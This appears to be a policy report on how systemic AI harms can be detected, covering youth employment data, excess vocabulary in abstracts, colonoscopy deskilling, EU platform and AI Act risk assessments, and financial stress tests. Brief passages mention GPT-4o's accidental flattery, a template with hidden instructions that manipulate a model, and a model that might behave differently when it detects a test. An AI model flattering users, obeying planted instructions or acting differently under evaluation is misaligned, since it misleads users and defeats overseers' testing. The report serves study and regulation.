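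The Danish comparison does not rule out a wider effect, because comparing firms can miss a harm that reaches all of them, just as an ordinary trial can miss a spillover. Suppose that every accountancy firm hires 10% fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, whether or not it uses AI yet. There would be no difference between adopters and non-adopters, even though a tenth of the openings had disappeared. The other Danish workplaces were not free of AI either, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to support it.

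Chatbots had meanwhile changed the work people did. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that supported AI had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, such as checking their output. In RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which summarises the research, Humlum warns that people who look only at headline employment and wages will miss such changes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Payroll data arrive every month, and researchers had published ratings of occupations' exposure in 2023, so someone could have started tracking the gap two years earlier. The first readings would have been hard to interpret, because a gap of a few points is small beside the pandemic's 13-point swing. But by 2024, a regular series would have shown that the gap was still growing after the advantage from the pandemic had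 gone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks the American payroll data, and the Norwegian researchers update their comparison monthly. Researchers should therefore notice future changes much sooner, at least in jobs already classified as exposed.

### Words that appear too often

Published text can reveal how far AI has spread without anyone admitting to using it. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2024 and the share they would have expected from its use in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence. The excess is:

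δ = p − q

Here p is the actual share and q the expected share. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. Some scientists wrote "delves" long before ChatGPT, so the word does not prove that a language model helped write any one abstract, but chance cannot explain such an increase across a million abstracts.

The same subtraction gives a minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI's help. Suppose that 20% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a given list, and that 33% actually do. If nothing else made these words more popular, AI must have influenced at least 13% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the listed words and others would have contained one anyway. Kobak and colleagues found a minimum of 13.5% for 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

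Scientists' vocabulary also changed during the pandemic, but the new words were mostly about the pandemic itself, including the virus and lockdowns. The excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic, as one would expect if many authors had started using the same writing tool rather than taken up a new topic.

The team first posted its results in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Abstracts are public soon after publication, so a monthly count could have picked up the change in 2023. The old abstracts also provide a baseline without advance planning, which the deleted chatbot conversations cannot. But the method works best early on, because authors who learn that "delves" looks suspicious can remove it, and people who read a lot of AI-written text may start using its typical words themselves.

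Investigators can use the count to see where AI use is common, which they need to know before they can compare its effects. A high count is not evidence of harm. Many scientists write in a second language, and help with their English may make good research easier to read.

### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such an effect. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers came from research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier.

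The researchers then compared the meaning of the papers to measure the range of topics they covered. Papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6% narrower than papers that did not. They also led to 22% less engagement among later researchers, measured by how much papers citing the same work built on each other. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

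Individual scientists gain while the group loses variety, and no scientist can see that loss from her own papers. The pattern is the same as in the randomised experiment with short stories, but here it appears in work that people chose to do themselves.

The individual gains are probably overstated, since ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more than others even without it. The narrowing also may not extend to science as a whole. AI papers make science narrower only if they displace work on other subjects, and they may instead be additional to the research that scientists would have done anyway.

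Most of this research used older forms of AI, because the records go back to 1980, so the result is more a warning about generative AI than a measurement of its effects. It also came late, after machine learning had been spreading through the sciences for well over a decade. Journals had published and dated all the papers, but software that can compare the meaning of millions of texts is fairly new. A research funder could now repeat the measurement every year.

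### More code, few extra releases

In software, the totals show that much of the apparent gain from AI does not reach users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

At the upper figure, programmers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, which is more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the additional code may make programs better or safer without producing a new version. But people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and these steps can delay releases. A company that judges its AI tools by how much code its staff write will consider them a great success even if its customers get little that they want.

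Code platforms record a change as soon as a programmer submits it, but the release may follow months later, and downloads later still. The earliest figures are therefore the ones that make AI tools look most productive. An investigator who compared coding with releases as soon as AI tools became common might have mistaken an ordinary delay for a lack of results. Repeating the comparison over several release cycles would distinguish the two.

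### What happened when doctors worked without AI

A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at whether doctors become worse at colonoscopy after AI starts helping them with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, but they continued to do some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

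| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5. None of the 19 doctors could have detected this fall from their own results. On average, each did 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after, so a typical doctor would have gone from 12 patients with an adenoma to 8. By the sample-size rule, a doctor would need about 840 examinations in each period to detect such a fall reliably. At 42 examinations every three months, the first 840 would take five years.

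Critics doubt that lost skill explains the result. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The last row of the table supports this objection. Doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed. Specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies also seem unlikely to have lost much of their skill in three months. They may have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would still matter to patients but might be easier to reverse.

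The clinics had all the data by March 2022, but the study appeared in August 2025. Clinics routinely record how often they find adenomas, so a health service could have pooled the figures every quarter and seen the fall within months. Comparing them with clinics that had not introduced AI would have helped to show whether the rate was falling everywhere. Such checks are possible only while doctors still do some examinations without AI, because records of AI-assisted examinations do not show how well doctors perform unaided.

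### Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

A fall after AI arrives is weak evidence that AI caused it, because other things change at the same time. Researchers therefore often subtract the change in a similar group that AI affected less, a method called difference-in-differences. The payroll figures show how this works. In November 2022, about 57% of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. For every 1,000 such workers, the numbers changed roughly as follows:

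| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Less exposed | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 627 young workers instead of 507. The shortfall is 120 workers, or 19%. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, cancels out. But the 19% measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and nobody can observe that.

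Researchers can test the assumption indirectly, for example by looking at people in the same occupations who should be less affected. Among workers aged 35 to 40, employment changed by almost exactly as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A general slump in demand for accountants or programmers should have hurt these workers too, so the cause must be something that mainly affects young people.

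Another check is whether the effect is larger where people use AI more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the American states with the highest use of Claude, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to improve their own work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers argue that interest rates, education and remote work would not naturally produce this pattern, but they present their findings as descriptive, not as proof of cause.

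The comparison can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose that 30 of the young people who could not get exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead. Without them, the less exposed occupations would have grown from 430 to 443, or 3%. The exposed occupations would then have needed only 587 workers to keep pace, and the shortfall would be 80 workers, or 14%. The calculation counts these 30 people twice, once as missing from the exposed occupations and once as growth in the comparison group, although AI caused that part of the growth.

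AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers in the United States, but the evidence does not establish by how much. The best way to find out would be to combine the strengths of the American and Danish research by linking payroll records up to 2026 to information on which firms adopted AI and when. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot currently do this because ADP removes the firms' identities before sharing its data. Even with those identities, they would need to compare whole occupations or regions as well as firms, because AI may also be reducing the hiring of young people at firms that have not adopted it.

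## Risk assessments that companies write about themselves

Statistics can reveal a harm only after it has begun. Companies often write risk assessments before they release a product, so these documents could give an earlier warning. They also show which harms an organisation thinks of when asked to look for them.

### What executives worry about

In the first half of 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held 62 interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026) illustrates the risks with a hiring manager who asks a language model to draft a job description. The model may have learned outdated practices from its training data. The manager may type confidential information into the request, or copy a template containing hidden instructions that manipulate the model. The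 draft may include invented requirements, and the manager may publish it without checking.

Van der Meulen and colleagues distinguish embedded risks, which come with the model, from enacted risks, which come from how a company uses it. A company can manage embedded risks by choosing suppliers carefully and insisting on notice of changes, and enacted risks by setting its own rules. For example, some organisations bar staff from using generative AI unless they have the expertise to challenge its answers.

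All of these risks concern the company itself. Suppose 10,000 hiring managers use the same model to write job adverts, and it tends to add a requirement for a university degree that the job does not need. Each advert would look normal, but people without degrees would find fewer jobs open to them. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention that qualified people might not apply, but they count this as a loss to the employer and do not discuss the effects on those people or on the labour market. The researchers were advising companies on how to manage their own technology, so this omission does not show that executives never think about such effects.

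Their advice could still help find systemic risks. They recommend that each company keep an inventory of its AI tools and record which model each one runs on. One company's inventory doesn't cover the tools other companies use, but an authority that collected several hundred inventories could count how many employers depend on the same model.

From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and notify a market surveillance authority of the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. If the final template requires deployers to name the model a system runs on, the authorities could detect monoculture from forms that deployers have to fill in anyway.

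### Three years of platform reports

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms to consider more than their own losses and assess risks in four areas every year. Hacker and colleagues summarise these areas as illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and the well-being of minors and others. The assessments must cover both actual and foreseeable effects.

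In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviews the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube published from 2023 to 2025, each more than 100 pages long. The review focuses on fundamental rights. ECNL found that the second and third rounds were better organised than the first, but saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

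TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" in 2025 without explaining which rights were most affected or how. Facebook listed ways in which its moderation "can" harm users, such as removing posts that break no rule, but did not report how often this had happened, so readers cannot tell whether the harm is growing.

ECNL found some of the missing evidence in other documents the platforms had published. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of those decisions, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the content at issue in more than three million complaints, although it says its automated moderation is more than 98% accurate.

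TikTok's two figures can both be true. If a platform makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong, it is 98% accurate. If all 20 people it treated wrongly appeal, along with 26 others, 20 of the 46 appeals, or 43%, will succeed. But TikTok does not discuss the difference in its risk assessment, so a reader cannot tell which decisions go wrong or whom they affect.

X made a weaker inference when it took its appeals as a sign that the labels limiting a post's reach were about 99% accurate. Users contested about 2% of these labels, and X overturned about 1% of the contested ones. The 99% figure therefore covers only contested labels, and a diffuse harm could easily go unnoticed among the other 98%.

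### Scores that nobody can add up

The reports are also hard to combine. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society criticises the Board's first overview for summarising the platforms' reports without examining them.

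Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rates its risk from illegal content as medium before precautions and low after them. Facebook splits the same risk into several types and gives each a tier. Its risk from child abuse material is tier 5 before precautions and tier 2 after them. Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether the risk from illegal content is greater on Pinterest or Facebook, or how large it is across all platforms.

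Watolla also accuses the Board of covering only risks that have already materialised. But the sentence Watolla quotes in support, that the overview "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", seems to mean the opposite. On that reading, the Board does not distinguish harms that have occurred from those that might. This is also a serious gap, because anyone looking for an early warning needs to know when a possible harm becomes real.

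The Board is more optimistic about the exercise. It presents its work as an overview rather than a judgement on whether platforms obey the law, and expects future editions to show which risks recur from year to year. That is reasonable for a first edition, since one year of data cannot show a trend, but later editions will show one only if the platforms use stable, comparable measures. The Commission has been more critical than the Board, and according to ECNL, the Commission's investigations, including one into TikTok, have exposed gaps in the assessments.

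Neither ECNL nor Watolla examined how platforms assess generative AI. Hacker and colleagues use the case of Grok, a chatbot built into X that produced sexual images of people without their consent, to explain why generative AI needs separate attention. Assessors would have to examine the model and X together to see both how easily users could make the images and how fast X could spread them. Hacker and colleagues therefore want platforms to reconsider every existing risk when they add generative AI, instead of treating it as one more feature.

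### What OpenAI must now assess

The first test of these rules on a chatbot will be ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

By January 2027, OpenAI must start to assess and reduce the systemic risks from its service and algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists these risks as illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

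Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, because this affects how many people see the work of news publishers. If a publisher loses readers this way, the loss is a spillover. ChatGPT's users might be satisfied with their answers, so OpenAI could not discover the harm by asking them.

It is less clear how far the assessment must cover ordinary chat. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They think chat might still count as one of the "related systems" that a search engine has to assess. Emotional reliance and flattery can occur without a web search, so if the assessment covers only search, OpenAI could examine ChatGPT's choice of sources thoroughly and write little about people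 who confide in it for hours.

Vetted outside researchers will be able to check some of the work by using their access to OpenAI's data to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

### How the Code of Practice finds risks

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, completed in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

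A signatory identifies systemic risks as follows:

1. It begins by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The list must draw on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides on this basis which risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.
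5. It writes scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm.

The first step is broad, and the Code's examples include discrimination, public mental health, economic security, the environment and the concentration of power. Developers must consider information from outside the company as well as their own monitoring. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and public surveys. The Code's introduction adds that developers should extrapolate current rates of adoption. A developer that took all this seriously would come across most of the harms that researchers have studied.

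The four compulsory risks are narrower:

| Compulsory risk | Official wording |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "attacks or accidents" involving such weapons or materials |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Cyber offence | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |

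In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), several lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that a draft of the Code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to rights and democracy, which they insisted they had never intended. The final Code is a compromise. Developers must consider these risks when they draw up their list, but may decide that the risks are not systemic.

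Hacker and colleagues doubt that the compromise will work, because the four compulsory risks will get most of the attention. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes a compliance framework that assesses exactly these four risks. This is only one company, and it may study other risks outside the framework.

### How a risk can drop off the list

The third step can exclude a risk from the assessment even if the developer follows the rules honestly. The Code's "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk include the AI Act's requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models.

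For example, a developer could list flattery in the first step as a risk to public mental health. In the third step, it might find that older and cheaper models flatter users about as much, conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models, and remove it from the list. Flattery might not fall under the compulsory risk of harmful manipulation either, because the definition covers "strategic" distortion that targets large populations or important decision-makers, whereas GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025 by accident. The developer has to describe its process to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require it to list the risks it rejected.

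The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues point out that discrimination or environmental damage may have no obvious market effect. They prefer to read "market" broadly, so that harm to fundamental rights counts, but a developer's lawyers might read it narrowly.

For the risks that remain, the Code requires developers to include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, and to let independent evaluators test the model unless it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. These requirements are useful, but the exception could exempt a model whose harms grow with use. A new model might score no higher than its predecessor on the relevant tests and still do far more damage because ten times as many people use it. A careful developer would notice this when writing its scenarios, but not from the test scores.

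The Code also lets developers express their estimates in words instead of numbers, although only numbers would help a regulator to see a harm that builds up across companies. Nobody can add up ten reports of a "moderate" risk. If ten developers each report a 5% to 10% chance of €100 million in damage, however, the expected total is €50 million to €100 million.

### Harm from many modest models

Suppose 20 modest models are on the market and 5% of clinics use each one. Their developers trained them on the same incomplete medical literature, so every model misses the same rare disease. None of the models is advanced enough for its developer to have duties concerning systemic risk. If the developers assessed the risk anyway, each would find that its model affected only one clinic in 20.

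Each developer could also correctly argue that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the clinics would switch to another that makes the same mistake. Yet together the 20 models would leave the disease undetected in every clinic that relied on them. A developer cannot find this harm by assessing only what its own model adds to the risk, however careful the assessment.

Hacker and colleagues treat such correlated failures of several models as a separate level of systemic risk, which the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models tends to miss. A leading developer could still use the Code to examine how its own model might contribute to monoculture, because the Code's possible sources of risk include a model's number of users, discriminatory bias and interactions with other AI systems. But the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities, and these provisions do not apply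 to developers of less advanced models.

Extending the duty to all 20 developers might not help much. None of them controls the other models or sees how clinics use them, so each could easily write only a vague paragraph about a shared weakness. One laboratory that tested all the models on the same medical cases would be more likely to find the weakness.

### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that developers whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties.

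Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). She would not name the developers. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

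The question about monitoring comes closest to systemic risk in the broad sense. None of the subjects Virkkunen mentioned concerned risks that developers had considered and rejected. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. That should improve the treatment of risks that have already caused an incident.

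Developers that fail to answer the AI Office's requests for information, or give incomplete or misleading answers, face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself and demand access to source code. It can ultimately fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The European Commission states on its AI Act help site that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that the Commission has used technical discussions to improve their practices. Since these discussions are private, outsiders cannot tell how much those practices have improved. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims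 about computing power and test results.

### Why the reports are thin

A lack of data cannot fully explain why the platform reports are weak. Companies often lack data on diffuse harms, and even a platform that counts the illegal posts it removes does not know how many it missed. But YouTube and TikTok had published their appeal figures elsewhere and still did not use them to examine how often their moderation went wrong.

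Legal caution explains this omission better. A company that describes a serious risk in detail gives regulators and claimants evidence that it knew about the risk. California's lawsuit, for example, used incidents that OpenAI had published. Vague wording is safer because a company can hardly be wrong when it writes that a harm "can" occur. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but a court outside the EU could still use a report as evidence.

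ECNL puts more weight on the lack of guidance, and urges the Commission to specify what data platforms must disclose. The variety of scales supports this explanation, because companies had to invent their own. Guidance would make the reports easier to compare, but it might not make them more candid. Over three rounds, the platforms improved the layout but left the content much the same, which one would expect if they wanted to look thorough without admitting much. If clear instructions lead to better evidence in the next rounds, ECNL's explanation will look stronger.

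The best argument for these assessments is that they give outsiders something to check. ECNL could compare TikTok's claim of 98% accuracy with its appeals figures only because the law required the company to publish both. The reports are also dated, so if a harm appears in 2028, anyone will be able to see which companies named it in 2026. The assessments have improved somewhat with practice, and four of the five platforms now have a separate section on fundamental rights, which most lacked in the first round.

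Regulators could learn more from these assessments by asking companies which harms they have discussed but do not measure. Before the GPT-4o update, an honest answer from OpenAI would have included flattery. If several developers had given the same answer, the AI Office would have known what to measure first. Companies would probably be more candid in their confidential reports to the AI Office than in the published summaries, but researchers could not check those reports.

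## Sector-wide supervision by public bodies

A company that assesses its own risks has no duty to find out what happens when many others act the same way. In finance, public bodies have taken on that duty since the 2008 crisis, and they can legally require the firms they supervise to provide data. Central banks are probably the existing institutions best placed to spot a systemic risk of AI early.

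### Supervising each bank and supervising the system

Microprudential supervisors check whether each bank is safe, for instance whether it has enough capital to absorb its losses, while macroprudential supervisors check whether the financial system as a whole would hold up. A bank that sells bonds when prices start to fall is protecting itself, and its microprudential supervisor would probably approve. If 50 banks sell the same bonds on the same day, the price collapses and they may all lose more than if none had sold.

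Before 2008, supervisors concentrated on individual firms and missed many of the links between them. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues give the insurer AIG as an example in their December 2025 report on AI for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). AIG had ties to much of the financial system, but even the firms it had contracts with could not see most of its exposures, and they rushed to close their positions when it ran into trouble. Fauvrelle and Rohár (2025) write in *Preparing for systemic risks in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that mathematical risk models also contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, because people understood them poorly until the system was under severe stress.

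Governments responded by creating bodies to watch the whole financial system. The G20 countries founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate national authorities, though its decisions are not binding. The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. In the UK, a 2012 law gave the job to the Financial Policy Committee, which works mainly by "identifying, monitoring and taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks" (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). The committee can make banks hold more capital when it thinks risks are building up, even if no single bank has done anything wrong.

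### How one firm's AI risk becomes systemic

*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the European Central Bank's framework for how AI risks inside one firm, such as biased training data or a faulty forecast that nobody checks, can become systemic. The two conditions are technological penetration (how many firms use AI, and for how many tasks) and supplier concentration. A fault stays local if few firms use AI and they buy it from many suppliers, but when most firms rely on a few similar models, they are likely to share the same biases, and one supplier's failure could disrupt them all.

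Leitner and colleagues note that the change from local to systemic risk need not be linear, as a simple calculation shows. If a share p of banks use AI and are split equally among k suppliers, the chance that two randomly chosen banks use the same supplier is about p²/k. This chance is 0.4% when 20% of banks use AI from ten suppliers, and 32% when 80% use AI from two. Adoption is four times as high and there are a fifth as many suppliers, but 80 times as many pairs of banks share a supplier. These figures understate the problem if different suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

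The framework was a starting point, and Leitner and colleagues admitted that discussion of the subject was still largely conjecture. The ECB returned to the subject in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the new research found that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, an outage at one provider could affect both a bank that uses it to score loans and a fund that uses it to pick shares.

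Cecchetti and colleagues examine how AI could worsen each of the familiar sources of financial crises: common exposures, links between firms, services with no alternative provider, heavy borrowing, and the mismatch between money that customers can withdraw at once and assets that take time to sell. For example, models learn little about rare events because their training data contain few of them. If every bank's model underestimates the same rare loss, news about that loss could start a run on many banks at once, even before the loss occurs.

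According to the report, adjusting existing rules would probably be enough for now. Banks might need more capital and cash, and exchanges might need broader circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. The report also recommends that supervisors build their own AI systems if possible. Authorities that depend on commercial tools may rely on the industry's own assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008. The report is a good guide to where supervisors should look, but it does not estimate how likely or how large these effects would be.

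### What supervisors measure and what they lack

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) shows how far authorities have progressed with this monitoring. It draws on an early 2025 survey that received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

| Question | What authorities collect | What is missing |
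|---|---|---|
| How widely do firms use AI? | Most authorities collect data, usually through surveys | A common definition of AI |
| Do firms depend on the same suppliers? | Many surveys ask about AI from outside suppliers | Few ask how critical the service is |
| Do firms' models behave alike? | A few authorities look for correlated market movements or ask firms about herding | Any direct measure of how models interact |
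| What would happen under stress? | Nothing specific to AI-driven correlations | Stress-test results |

Supervisors therefore know the most about how widely firms have adopted AI and the least about how similar their models are, which matters most for monoculture. The FSB suggests counting how many firms use each popular model, but the counts could be misleading because firms label modified models differently. Some report a model they bought and modified as "third-party", while others report it as "internally developed". If ten banks adapt the same model and each reports it as its own, a survey will show ten separate models.

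The data also come too rarely to give much warning. Fewer than half of the authorities collected them every year, and none did so more often. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority survey firms every two years. If the use of AI agents doubled every year, it would be four times the last survey's figure just before the next survey.

Researchers can sometimes use a chatbot's outages to learn whether investors rely on it. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with outages of ChatGPT. Outages are useful natural experiments because their timing usually has little to do with the stock market. However, they don't show whether the chatbot leads investors to all make the same mistake.

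The FSB's newest guidance, from October 2026, lists 12 sound practices for financial institutions (Lai, 2026, in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Better practice at each firm should reduce ordinary failures. It does less to prevent correlated behaviour across firms, and could even increase it if every careful firm chose the same well-tested supplier.

The Bank of England has gone further in studying the system as a whole. In April 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament that financial firms did not appear to be using generative AI or agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that this could change rapidly (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026) reports that the Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank are now simulating markets to learn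 when trading agents might herd, and are considering whether circuit breakers or emergency off-switches would help. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this and listed years of surveys, round tables and guidance, though much of this work consists of asking firms what they do. The committee had also asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let financial authorities oversee them directly. At the time of Breeden's letter, the government had designated none.

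### A stress test for the whole system

The MPs' other main request was a stress test for AI. An ordinary stress test asks each bank whether it could survive a given shock. A system-wide test also asks what the firms would do to each other:

1. The authority writes a scenario, such as a 4% fall in bond prices within a week, and sends it to banks, insurers and funds.
2. Each firm calculates its losses and reports how it would react, for example by selling bonds, borrowing money or refusing to lend.
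3. The authority adds up the answers. It may find that funds plan to borrow from banks that plan to stop lending.
4. It estimates how far the combined sales would push prices down, and sends the new prices to the firms.
5. The firms answer again, and the process continues until their answers settle.

The later rounds can matter more than the first. Suppose that each fall of 1% makes firms sell enough to push prices down by another r%. An initial fall of s then grows to:

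s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the initial fall of 4% becomes 8%. If AI systems make firms react more alike and r rises to 0.75, the same 4% fall becomes 16%. A bank that tested itself only against the initial 4% fall would get the same result in both cases.

A version for AI could test the firms' systems directly on the same scenarios. The authority would write perhaps 200 scenarios, some containing ordinary news and others false reports. Each firm would run them through the system it actually uses, with its own instructions and data, but disconnected from the market. It would repeat each scenario several times, because the same model can give different answers, and send the resulting orders to the authority.

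The authority would then remove the part of each order that any sensible trader would place, as researchers did in the simulated market, and calculate how strongly the remainders are correlated. Suppose 20 firms' remainders each have a standard deviation of £10 million. If they are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about £45 million. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about £116 million, although each firm's own orders look the same in both cases. Giving human traders the same scenarios would show whether AI had made the firms more alike.

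Such a test could give warning before a crash, provided firms ran it before letting the systems trade. Its results would go out of date whenever a supplier updated its model, and a model that detected the test might behave differently in a real market. The authority would also find only the reactions that its scenarios provoked. These limits are reasons to repeat and vary the test, but they do not justify skipping it. In October 2026, the Bank of England was still considering whether to stress-test AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

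### Hiring, schools and the media

Most other sectors lack the institutions that make sector-wide supervision possible in finance. A bank needs a licence and must answer its supervisor's questions, while an employer needs no licence to read job applications. Financial losses can also be added up in money, but there is no common unit for harms such as pupils getting less writing practice and newspapers losing readers.

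The AI version of the stress test needs less data than the ordinary one because the authority invents the cases. A labour inspectorate could send 1,000 fictional applications from well-qualified people to the screening systems of many employers, so nobody would have to hand over a real applicant's file. If two employers each reject 40% of the applicants and their decisions are independent, about 16% will be rejected by both. If 35% are rejected by both, the two systems share most of their errors. The inspectorate would still need permission or a legal power to use the systems, but it could start with the software vendors, because there are far fewer of them than employers.

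An education ministry could ask every AI tutor on the market to explain the same 500 problems and count the mistakes the tutors share. For news, researchers can ask public chatbots identical questions without any publisher's help. Universities would be better suited to this than a government department, because a state body that graded answers about politics would raise fears for press freedom.

These tests would find shared mistakes, but not slow changes in people, such as pupils ceasing to think for themselves. To detect those changes, an authority would need to take measurements over several years.

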